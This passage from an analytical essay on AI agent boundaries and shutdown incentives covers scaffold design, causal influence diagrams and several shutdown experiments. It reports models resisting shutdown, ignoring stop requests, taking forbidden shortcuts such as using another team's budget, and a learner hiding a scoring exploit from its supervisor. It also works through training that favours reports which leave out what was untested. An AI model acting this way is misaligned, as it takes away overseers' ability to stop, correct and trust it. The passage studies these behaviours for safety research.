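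The sufficient recall test can count one person as two agents. Suppose a woman leaves herself a note not to take the train, and by evening has forgotten why. She fails the test because she has to guess how carefully she thought about it that morning, but most of us would say she is one person with a poor memory. The test therefore seems better at identifying when calls may fail to coordinate than at counting agents. If two calls share a goal but fail the test, an analyst can still treat them as one agent, but shouldn't assume that they follow the best joint plan.

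### The Cartesian cut

Between the calls, the scaffold's own code is running, and it controls a good deal of what happens. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between model and scaffold after Descartes's separation of mind and body. In a typical agent, the scaffold's side of the boundary includes:

- *stopping*, or when a run ends;
- *retries*, or what happens after an error;
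- *permissions*, or which tools the model can use and how often;
- *memory format*, or how the scaffold stores information and presents it to the model.

The model learns about these functions only through the text or structured data that the scaffold puts in its prompt. A retry limit that never appears there can end a run before the model has had a chance to plan for it. Brains lack this division because the parts that predict are densely connected to the parts that store memories and control muscles. People also use notebooks and calculators, but they don't usually rely on separate software to select their actions.

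The paper compares three ways of dividing control:

| Design | Where most of the control is | Expected advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded service | With people and strict software limits | Helps with planning and checking without acting on its own | People may trust bad advice or stop checking it |
| Cartesian agent | Split between the model and the scaffold | Quick to build, and easy to log and restrict | Small changes to the scaffold can change its behaviour |
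| Integrated agent | Inside the learned system | Copes better when its environment changes | Harder to restrict or audit |

The kind of coding agent described so far is a Cartesian agent. A boundary around the model alone would leave out much of what controls the agent. The same boundary would include more of what controls an integrated agent, and less of what controls a bounded service, where people decide whether to act on the model's advice.

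But a control function isn't necessarily a decision. Suppose the scaffold stops every run after 50 calls. If this began to leave users with broken code, the limit would stay at 50 until a developer or another program changed it. Like the thermostat's rule, the limit strongly affects what happens but doesn't adapt.

Training can also move control from the scaffold to the model. When developers train a model on whole runs with tools, it can learn when to stop, what to save and how to recover from errors, so the scaffold no longer needs separate rules for these. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this trend will continue unless something counteracts it, and that it will leave overseers with fewer external controls. This is a forecast, since the paper reports no new experiments. The paper also notes that how a model was trained doesn't settle where control lies, because a model trained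 on whole runs is still part of a Cartesian agent if the scaffold holds the stopping rule and permissions.

### Same weights, different scaffold

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, measured how much changing only the scaffold can change a model's behaviour. He tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection). With each combination, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 100 questions that required facts from several articles. He scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the correct ones.

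Scaffolds with tool use scored between 0.142 and 0.284, and those without it scored between 0 and 0.099. This gap is partly an artefact. The tool-use instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer, so scaffolds without tool use had no proper way to finish.

Adding reflection, an instruction to assess progress after each step, lowered the small model's score with the tool-only scaffold from 0.284 to 0.212. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. Results also depended on the task. On mathematics problems, the small model got 22% right with tool use alone, 43% with structured reasoning and reflection added, and 24% with all five components.

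The harm from reflection in the small model held up over ten repetitions, but the results for the larger model and for mathematics each come from a single set of 100 questions. For the small model on the first task, the components' effects were mostly additive, and a simple sum of them explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scaffolds.

Liu's "memory" component was also only an instruction to keep track of facts, with no external storage, so the experiment doesn't test memory that would let an agent notice that a tool had stopped working. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, the differences almost disappeared, and Liu gives a range of only 0.395 to 0.398. However, he also reports that adding the memory instruction to one scaffold lowered its score by 5%, which doesn't fit within that range. Instructions like these may therefore matter less for current models, at least on short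 question-answering tasks.

In a narrower experiment, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how a model chooses between calling a tool and replying in text. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, they removed parts of the scaffold's text from Qwen3-8B's prompt and measured how likely the model was to begin a tool call in response to a coding task. Some requests were neutral, and others asked the model only to analyse or discuss the code.

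| Scaffold text in the prompt | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| No format template | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% |
| No tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

Calls understandably almost vanish without the format template, since it contains the instructions for writing one. The last row is more surprising, because the model begins a call almost every time even though the prompt no longer describes any tools, and even when the user only wants a discussion. This looks like a learned response to the template, since the model has no information about what a call could achieve. When the prompt includes the tool descriptions, whether the model begins a call depends much more on the request.

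Effects like these make it risky to judge an agent's safety by questioning the model on its own. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation in a short paragraph and ask a model what it would do. In one example, the model is told that the company will retire its weights tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself.

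A deployed agent probably wouldn't encounter the situation in that form. It might see colleagues discussing lunch, a fire safety document, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update to a new model. Unlike a bare model choosing "yes" or "no", it would have to work out that the email meant its own replacement, and it could then take many small actions and respond to their results, with the help of stored memories and prompts that encourage planning.

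Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests when a scaffold gave them tools, without any special attack on their safeguards. They also cite a test of machine learning engineering in which a better scaffold raised the share of OpenAI o1-preview's solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. This shows that the model's performance alone was a poor guide to what it could do with a scaffold, but not that the scaffolded model had different goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary, but it gives an analyst good reason to test whole runs with the scaffold in place.

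### Is the scaffold just plumbing?

You could accept all this evidence and still think that the scaffold decides nothing. On this view, it only passes text to the model and passes the model's actions on. A different prompt leads to a different choice, but the model still makes that choice, just as a diner given a different menu may order something else but still chooses the meal.

Gong and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found a vector, a pattern of activity inside Qwen3-8B, that controls whether the model begins a tool call. Adding the vector during requests for analysis raised the share of responses that began with a tool call from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it during requests to write code lowered the share from 100% to 0%. They chose these requests because the model's responses to them differed so clearly.

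The vector also worked in much longer conversations from a telecom benchmark, though less reliably. Adding it produced a tool call in 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of the calls the model would otherwise have made. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The prompts stayed the same, so the last step in this choice takes place inside the model. These results don't show whether the model would choose differently if the effects of tool calls changed, as a decision-maker would.

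The two-tool example allows a more direct test of the plumbing view. In the original design, the model reads the log. In an alternative design, the scaffold counts failures itself, and the prompt lists only one tool at a time. After three failures in a row, the scaffold replaces that tool with the other one, and the model requests whichever tool is listed. The two systems behave identically from the outside, as both request tool A 96% of the time before the swap and 4% afterwards.

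An analyst can tell them apart by replacing one part at a time with something that can't adapt:

| Design | Delete the log or counter | Replace the model with a script that requests the first tool listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model reads the log | Stops adapting | Stops adapting |
| The scaffold counts failures | Stops adapting | Keeps adapting |

When the model reads a log of failures, it uses that record to make a new choice. It couldn't do this without the record, so it is natural to treat the model and memory together as one decision-maker.

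A scaffold that counts failures is not just passive infrastructure, because the counter chooses the tool and a trivial script could replace the model. The counter may be only a few lines of code, but so is a simple bandit algorithm, and by the same construction the counter's choice of tool is a decision. Anyone who finds it absurd to call those few lines an agent is objecting to how little the definition requires.

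Many real scaffolds fall between these two designs. Like the counter, the monitors that Alderete and colleagues built ran outside the main model and detected changes, but they used a second model, and the main model still had to work out the new rule. Further training can also move a product from one design towards the other. If developers train the model to keep track of failing tools, a later version might keep adapting after they delete the counter, as long as its prompt still lists both tools and includes the results of earlier requests. An analyst would then need to repeat the replacement test for each new version.

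## How does a wider boundary change the incentive to avoid shutdown?

Suppose an operator sees a coding agent editing the wrong project and tells it to stop. Anyone can check whether the system stops without deciding which part of it makes the decisions. It is harder to tell whether any part of the system would gain by carrying on, because that depends on what the analyst counts as the decision-maker and what utility it has.

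### Requests, responses and shutdowns

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the shutdown problem with a causal influence diagram whose main variables form a chain:

earlier decisions → request → response → shutdown → human's utility

The system makes the earlier decisions and chooses the response. The request, $H$, is 0 if the human asks the system to shut down. The shutdown variable, $S$, is 0 if the system has shut down along with any subagents, such as other runs that a coding agent has started to handle parts of its task. A system is *obedient* if

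$$P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1,$$

which means that it shuts down with certainty whenever somebody makes the request.

The "do" matters because without it a system could pass by never receiving a request. Carey and Everitt give the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. If it kept every user so engaged that nobody asked it to stop, it would never have disobeyed anyone. But obedience depends on what the chatbot would do if somebody asked, so it isn't obedient if it would respond by opening a new window and continuing the conversation.

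The definition requires only that everything stops. It doesn't mention a decision-maker, so a coding agent counts as obedient whether the model stops requesting tools when asked or the scaffold ends the run without input from the model.

The diagram separates the response from the shutdown because one can happen without the other. A model might reply that it is stopping while a subagent it started keeps working, or an operator might cut the power regardless of the model's reply. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, Perez (2026) warns that control over AI agents is divided among many actors, so stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. An analyst who draws a narrow boundary can easily mistake the end of one part's activity for a shutdown. A model call, for instance, ends every time the model finishes its output.

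### Why obedience is not enough

An obedient system can still avoid shutdown if it influences whether the human asks for one. A coding agent might do this by giving its operator a misleading account of its progress. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the human to be *vigilant*, which means asking for a shutdown whenever it would be better than letting the system continue, given what the human can observe:

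$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{pa}_H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \text{pa}_H] \implies H = 0.$$

Here $U$ is the human's utility, $U_{S=0}$ is what it would be if the system shut down, and $\text{pa}_H$ is the human's information. Vigilant people can ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and someone who always asks is vigilant even if they know nothing about the system.

Even obedience and vigilance leave a loophole, because a system can make itself indispensable. If a coding agent is halfway through replacing a shop's payment system, stopping it might leave customers unable to pay. A vigilant operator would reasonably let it finish. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the system to be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down must leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

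A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system never makes the human worse off than neutral in expectation. Whenever stopping looks better than continuing, the human asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The system therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is at least neutral.

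This guarantee applies to a system together with a particular human. The same coding agent might be shutdown instructable under an experienced engineer but not under a distracted one. The guarantee also allows some manipulation, as long as the system does enough good to make up for it. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power.

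Shutdown instructability is defined by behaviour, so it doesn't explain why a system shuts down. The system might have no reason to continue, or it might have a strong reason but no way to avoid shutdown. To predict what it will do once it can avoid shutdown, an analyst has to look at its incentives, and therefore has to choose a boundary.

### One stop request, four boundaries

In an example with invented numbers, an operator asks a coding agent that is fixing a bug to stop in 20% of its runs, for reasons unrelated to how well the run is going. An uninterrupted run fixes the bug with probability 0.90, and a run that stops early never fixes it. Early in a run, the agent can block later stop requests. This takes effort away from the bug and lowers the probability of fixing it to 0.85, but no run stops early.

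An analyst could draw the boundary in four ways:

- *One planning call.* The call writes a plan, and its utility is a grade that the plan receives before any work begins.
- *All the model's calls.* They share one utility, which is 1 if the run fixes the bug and 0 otherwise.
- *The calls and the stop handler.* The stop handler is the part of the scaffold that receives a request and ends the run. Suppose that its rule is also chosen for task success, so that it can simply ignore requests.
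- *The whole deployment.* This includes the operator and developers, who lose 5 whenever the agent continues after a request.

| Decision-maker | Leave the stop alone | Interfere with the stop | Ignore requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One planning call | Same grade | Same grade | Not an option |
| All the model's calls | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.85 | Not an option |
| The calls and the stop handler | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
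| The whole deployment | 0.72 | 0.85 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.15 | 0.90 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.10 |

The planning call has no incentive to avoid shutdown, because no chain of arrows leads from the shutdown to its grade. The model's calls taken together do have this incentive, because they gain 0.13 by interfering with the shutdown. A single call would have it too if its utility were task success and it could affect the stop, so the incentive doesn't come from the number of calls inside the boundary.

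A wider boundary can strengthen or weaken the incentive to avoid shutdown, depending on what it adds to the agent. Adding the stop handler leaves the utility unchanged but gives the decision-maker a way to avoid shutdown without effort, which makes avoiding it more attractive. Adding the operator and developers changes the utility so that obeying becomes the best choice.

### How costly disobedience has to be

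Let $c$ be the cost of continuing after a request. Interfering is better than leaving the stop alone if

$$0.85 - 0.2c > 0.72, \quad \text{so} \quad c < 0.65,$$

and ignoring requests is better than obeying them if

$$0.90 - 0.2c > 0.72, \quad \text{so} \quad c < 0.90.$$

Between these two values, the conclusion depends on how the analyst treats the stop handler. If $c$ is 0.80, interfering gives 0.69 and ignoring requests gives 0.74. An analyst who treats the handler as fixed would conclude that the deployment does best by obeying, while one who treats its rule as a decision would conclude that it does best by ignoring the operator.

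The second threshold equals the probability of success and doesn't depend on how often the operator asks. At each request, the deployment chooses between stopping, which is worth nothing, and a 0.90 chance of success at cost $c$.

How often the operator asks for a stop does affect interference, because interfering takes effort in every run but helps only in runs with a request. If the operator asked in 5% of runs, leaving the stop alone would give 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, slightly better than the 0.85 from interfering. The model's calls would then have no incentive to interfere, even if disobedience had no downside. For this reason, an agent might leave a rarely used stop alone but start interfering once operators use it more often.

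When the boundary includes the whole deployment, the shutdown still lies on a path to the utility, and by the formal definition there is still an instrumental control incentive on it. But the incentive is now to make sure that the shutdown happens when someone requests it, because forcing every run to continue would lower the expected utility from 0.72 to −0.10. The path criterion doesn't show whether an incentive favours or opposes shutdown, so an analyst has to calculate the utilities to find out.

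Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a similar issue about a well-known informal argument that agents with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves because doing so helps them achieve it. He replies that an agent may also have goals that count against self-preservation, such as respecting people's preferences. Whether the agent tries to preserve itself therefore depends on all its goals and their weights. In the example, once respecting the operator's request is worth more than 0.90, it outweighs task success.

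The incentive also depends on what the loss of 5 represents. If it is the harm done by work that should have stopped, the deployment incurs it whether or not the operator asks. If it is a penalty for disobedience, the agent can avoid it by preventing the operator from asking. If this took as much effort as interfering with the stop, the agent would get 0.85 with no penalty, more than the 0.72 it gets by leaving the operator alone. Vigilance is meant to exclude this strategy.

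Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent in this position. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that somebody presses it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it manipulated the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. Thorstad mentions that one could respond by rejecting the assumption that the agent is indifferent to manipulation.

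### Conflict inside a safe deployment

The whole deployment does best by obeying, but some of its parts may not. If the developers trained the model only for task success, its calls still gain 0.13 by interfering, even though this leaves the operator and developers worse off. A diagram with a single utility for the deployment doesn't show this conflict.

The drawbacks of disobedience affect the model's behaviour only if something conveys them to the model. The developers could penalise interference in training, or explain in the prompt that stop requests take priority. They could also make it impossible for the model to interfere with the stop, so that the conflict remains but the model can't act on it. To predict what the model will do, an analyst has to check which of these the developers have done.

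In a simple scaffold, the stop handler is a few lines of fixed code that end the run when a stop request arrives. Like the limit of 50 calls, it would keep doing this even if stopping had worse consequences, so its behavior isn't a decision. There is then no option to ignore requests without penalty, and the analyst should treat the handler as part of the environment.

But the handler's rule could become a decision without anybody intending it. Suppose a program automatically revises the scaffold to improve its score on a benchmark, and the benchmark counts a stopped run as a failure. If a revision that made the handler ignore stop requests raised the score from 0.72 to 0.90, the program would keep it. An experimenter could test for this by no longer counting stopped runs as failures and checking whether the program still produced handlers that ignore stop requests.

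Developers can also remove the incentive by changing the utility. *Utility indifference* compensates the system for being stopped, so that it expects to do equally well either way. In the example, each stopped run would receive 0.90, so leaving the stop alone would be worth 0.90, against 0.85 for interfering. To ensure that the system also obeys, Carey and Everitt add a penalty for continuing after a request to stop.

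A system of this kind makes its earlier decisions as if no shutdown request could arrive, so it may start subagents that nobody can stop. *Causal indifference* avoids this problem because the system plans for both a world with a request and one without, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. It therefore has a reason to keep its subagents stoppable. But neither method gives it a reason to keep the human properly informed.

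### Training methods that ignore being overridden

An interruption during training might teach a system to avoid interruptions. Whether it does depends on the training method, as Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of tasks in which a learner repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Their *modified-action* version adds a function

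$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. The policy might choose to run the tests, for example, while a supervisor's intervention causes the system to halt.

They compare four learning methods:

- *Evolution strategies* try out many policies and favour those that earn the most reward in total. If interruptions reduce the total, policies that avoid them do better.
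- *Q-learning* estimates how valuable each action is in each state. After every step it updates its estimate for the action that took place, on the assumption that the best action will take place at every later step. It never expects an override, so it ends up with the same policy as if there were none.
- *Virtual Sarsa* is similar, but it estimates the value of later steps using the action that its own policy would choose. It also ignores overrides.
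- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that actually takes place next. It therefore takes account of overrides at later steps and ignores the possibility of one at the current step.

Langlois and Everitt tested these methods on three small tasks. In the first, a supervisor might interrupt the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disabled an off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the path gave a small reward but made the learner's later actions partly random.

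The third task offered a choice between a simulated job and a real one. Doing the job honestly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1 more point in either. If the learner chose the real job, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the simulated policy exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the job with a 3-point penalty.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Choice of job | Exploits the flaw |
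| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Real | In both |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Real | In both |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulated | In both |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Real | Only in reality |

Evolution strategies earned the highest reward on the third task by learning to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the scoring flaw outside it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not hide the exploit, so the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt think these two are arguably the best choices despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious. For each method, all 100 training runs on this task led to the same policy.

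A learner that ignores overrides, including being switched off, has the disadvantage of also ignoring damage that makes its own actions unreliable, as the whisky example illustrates.

The results also depend on how the developers record an override. Q-learning ignores an override if the record contains the action that took place. If the record instead contains the action the learner chose, Q-learning treats the interruption as an ordinary consequence of that action and learns to avoid being interrupted. The same question arises when a stop handler replaces a model's tool request with a halt. A training method that scores whole runs and reinforces the text the model wrote would presumably treat the halt as a consequence of that text. In this respect the method seems closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, although Langlois and Everitt didn't test language models.

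In these experiments, the system that adapts is the learned policy together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the override mechanism to the decision rule because they assume that the agent adapts optimally. If the agent were trained with Q-learning and its record contained the actions that took place, an experimenter wouldn't find that arrow. An analyst who includes the training process in the boundary therefore also has to know how the training works to determine whether there is an incentive to avoid interruption.

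### Unfinished maths problems

Most shutdown experiments on language models study frozen models during a run. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which he considers the most comprehensive so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would start a program that would shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

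According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the experimenters told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. When they told it that the instruction took priority over all others, it resisted in 2%.

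Schlatter and colleagues varied the model and the prompt. Their results are evidence about the model across a run, in the scaffold and environment they used. The experiments resemble the example in which all the model's calls share task success as their utility, since shutdown prevented the models from finishing the problems. But in the original prompt, the researchers asked the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think that shutting down mattered more. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that the models kept working on the task.

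The effect of the added instruction has two possible explanations. The models may have been pursuing task success and given it up when the prompt introduced a more important goal. Or they may have misunderstood what the user wanted until the prompt made it clear. Thorstad cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that supports the second explanation. When the team told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by requesting the next problem, the resistance disappeared.

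The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If self-preservation had caused the resistance, this explanation should have increased it. The result fits better with a misunderstanding, or with a goal of getting the work done, since a more capable replacement could presumably finish it.

Thorstad's other objections are mainly to a stronger claim, that it will be difficult to shut down AI systems whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He notes that continuing with the maths problems would do no significant harm, and that a single study of one task can't support such a broad claim. The lack of harm matters less if the question is only whether a run can have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

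He also says that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair when the prompt includes the instruction to comply, but without it, two other models also resisted in most runs.

An experimenter could learn more about the incentive by changing whether shutdown would interrupt the task. If the warning arrived after the last problem, shutting down would not affect the model's success at the task. A model that resisted only while problems remained would be responding to the effect of shutdown on task success.

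### Stop requests in the middle of real work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to turn almost any recorded task into a shutdown test. They cut off the recording partway through, insert a stop request and ask a model to respond. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three datasets: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are benchmarks for coding and command-line work, and SWE-chat, which consists of recorded sessions with real developers. With six kinds of stop request and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 tests.

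The scaffold let the model stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the operator. With these options, the model did not comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on the SWE-chat sessions, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

The experimenters also ran the two benchmarks without signatures, and in some Terminal-Bench tasks they hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or other data that the model had to read. In those cases the model should have carried on. The Terminal-Bench results were:

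| Model | Didn't comply, with signatures | Didn't comply, without signatures | Stopped for a hidden request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

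Fable 5 shows how much the scaffold can matter. From the tests without signatures, an analyst might conclude that the model often resists shutdown. But it complied every time when signatures were added, so its earlier refusals probably had more to do with doubts about who was asking. The comparison is imperfect because the tests without signatures used only one position in each recording. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always complied with genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones.

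In 60.8% of the SWE-chat responses that failed to comply, the model had already checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt doesn't explain every refusal. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the stated reason was that the task took priority. A stated reason doesn't prove a motive, though, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified included no justification.

One of the six requests told the model that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes. This request produced the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three datasets, even though it never explicitly told the model to stop. You would expect this result if the utility was task success, because the model would have no reason to continue once the task no longer mattered. But the requests also differed in wording and apparent authority, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

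These experiments varied the model, the type of request, the task and its history, and whether the scaffold supported signatures. In most tests, the model gave one response, or two if it checked a signature, so the boundary is close to a single call. The tests cover the response in Carey and Everitt's diagram but not the earlier decisions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. The tests also don't measure whether the shutdown takes place. On the benchmarks, the controller blocked any further commands, and a reply agreeing to terminate doesn't show that a running process would have ended.

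The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimates were about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark transcripts. For the SWE-chat transcripts, the average was 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 after it.

### Shortcuts that help with the task

An experimenter can test whether a system acts for the sake of a goal by changing whether the action serves that goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses this method. It tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Two of the tasks involved shutdown controls. In one, the model had to preserve a training run before a cost-control system ended it. In the other, it had to finish some analyses before the company retired the machine it was working on. Shortcuts in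 the other tasks included using another team's budget without approval.

Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 attempts in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 of those attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

In the baseline version, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts. When the official procedure was blocked, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, they took it in 37 of 210 attempts. They still left the shortcut alone in more than four fifths of these attempts, even though this usually meant failing the task.

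Two further versions permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one of them. The rate was 7.6 percentage points lower when the shortcut was useless, a drop from 17 attempts to 1. This is good evidence that the models took the shortcut because of what it would achieve. But because the rules allowed it in both versions, the comparison doesn't show that models break rules for the same reason.

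Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate of shortcuts. If they had been weighing success against following a rule, higher stakes should have led to more shortcuts. But the baseline version produced only 4 shortcuts, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the model, the instructions and the environment, and observed whole runs. Their results therefore apply to the model and scaffold combined, and they support treating task success as at least part of the utility. They are weaker evidence about shutdown in particular. The overall rate combines shutdown controls with budgets and account permissions, and the models kept a training job or a machine running, which isn't the same as avoiding their own shutdown.

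All ten models also used the same simple scaffold, so the experiment can't show how much the scaffold contributed. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the experimenters blocked the official procedure again in the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. When the experimenters added an approved way to report that the procedure was blocked, the number fell to 4 of 18. A reminder of the policy had the same effect. Developers could build either measure into a scaffold without changing the model's weights.

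## What changes when people, retraining and other running copies are included?

In the shutdown example, the operator and developers lost a fixed amount whenever the agent disobeyed. In a real deployment, a system can change how people respond to it, and developers then use those responses to revise the system. For example, an analyst who reads only the ordinary diagram of a recommender system can miss an incentive.

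### Predicted clicks

People worry that recommender systems push users towards extreme views, because it is easier to predict which posts extreme users will click on. One proposal aims to remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, instead of their actual clicks.

Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it succeeds depends on how the company built the predictor. Suppose past users with mild opinions clicked twice a day when shown plain posts, but when shown provocative posts, their opinions hardened and they clicked five times a day. A predictor fitted to these users forecasts five clicks a day for a new mild user shown provocative posts, so the system shows provocative posts and the new user's opinions harden too.

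Now suppose that users become harder to sway. Provocative posts leave their opinions unchanged, and a mild user clicks on them only once a day. After the company refits the predictor, plain posts have the higher predicted clicks and the system switches to them. A predictor designed to estimate what users would click if their opinions stayed the same gives a different result:

| How the company built the predictor | Posts chosen when users are easily swayed | Posts chosen when users are hard to sway |
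| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to the clicks of past users | Provocative (5 against 2) | Plain (2 against 1) |
| Estimates clicks with opinions held fixed | Plain (2 against 1) | Plain (2 against 1) |

In the top row, the choice of posts depends on how posts affect opinions. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to test whether influence is goal-directed or only a side effect.

The paper's condition for trusting the path criterion allows only decision rules to have incoming arrows from other mechanisms. The fitted predictor violates this condition because it changes when users change but isn't a decision rule. The paper considers the condition reasonable for many systems, since causal modellers often assume independent mechanisms, and leaves a version of the criterion for dependent mechanisms to future work.

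### From clicks to approvals

Human oversight of a coding agent can have the same structure. The agent finishes a bug fix and writes a report, and a reviewer reads the report and approves or rejects the work. The developers fit a grader, a model that predicts whether a reviewer would approve, and use its scores to train the next version of the agent. For any one report, the ordinary diagram has two separate branches:

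report → reviewer's opinion of the work → approval

report → grader's score

If the utility is the grader's score, the reviewer's opinion isn't on any path to it, and the diagram allows no incentive to influence the reviewer. But the developers fitted the grader to past approvals, so the mechanised graph contains the path

how reviewers react to reports → grader → agent's decision rule

A similar path exists if the developers have no grader but reword the prompt after reading the rejections. The reviewers' reactions then affect the agent's later behaviour through the revised prompt.

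An analyst could restore the condition by studying only the period between two refits, when the grader is fixed. The path criterion then shows what the agent could gain from that grader. This is a reasonable way to analyse one release, but it doesn't explain why the grader favours certain reports or predict what the next grader will favour.

She could also draw the refitting as ordinary events in time:

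first report → approval → next grader → score of a later report

The approval is now on a causal path to a later score. If the utility includes later scores, the diagram allows an incentive to influence the reviewer in order to shape the next grader. If the developers train each version only on the scores its own reports receive, the utility might exclude those later scores, which would remove the incentive. Even then, the agent would be learning from a grader that had learned the reviewers' weaknesses.

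The reviewers may also change, reading reports more carefully after a bad release or no longer reading them closely after a year without problems. If they would review differently when the effects of reviewing changed, their way of reviewing is also a decision rule, and the condition allows arrows into it. But the diagram then contains several agents, and the path criterion covers only one agent making one decision.

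### Selection without aiming

Influence over reviewers can spread through this loop even if no version of the model is trying to influence anyone. Suppose the agent writes some candid reports that list what it didn't test and some smooth ones that leave this out. Its fixes work 70% of the time in both cases, but reviewers approve 60% of the candid reports and 80% of the smooth ones.

At first, 10% of reports are smooth. The developers train each new version on the approved reports, and the new version writes smooth and candid reports in the same proportions as the approved set. Because smooth reports are approved 4/3 times as often, the ratio of smooth to candid reports grows by a factor of 4/3 each round.

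| Training rounds | Smooth reports | Approved by reviewers | Fixes that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 62% | 70% |
| 5 | 32% | 66% | 70% |
| 10 | 66% | 73% | 70% |
| 20 | 97% | 79% | 70% |

This calculation applies even if the model has no information that reviewers exist. The model could be choosing between the two styles at random, with each round of training slightly shifting the probabilities.

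If the reviewers start running the code before they read the report, and approve exactly the fixes that work, they approve 70% of fixes whatever the report's style. The share of smooth reports then stops growing. The loop as a whole therefore responds to how easily reports sway reviewers. Here the training process is an agent, though the trained model may not be.

The claim that the loop *selects for* influencing reviewers is different from the claim that the model *aims* to influence them. The first means that versions which influence reviewers more are more likely to survive revision. The second means that the model would write differently if its reports affected reviewers differently. Selection could produce a model with this aim, since one that works out what persuades each reviewer should win more approvals than one with a fixed style, but the table would look the same whether or not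 the model had the aim.

### An experiment to tell them apart

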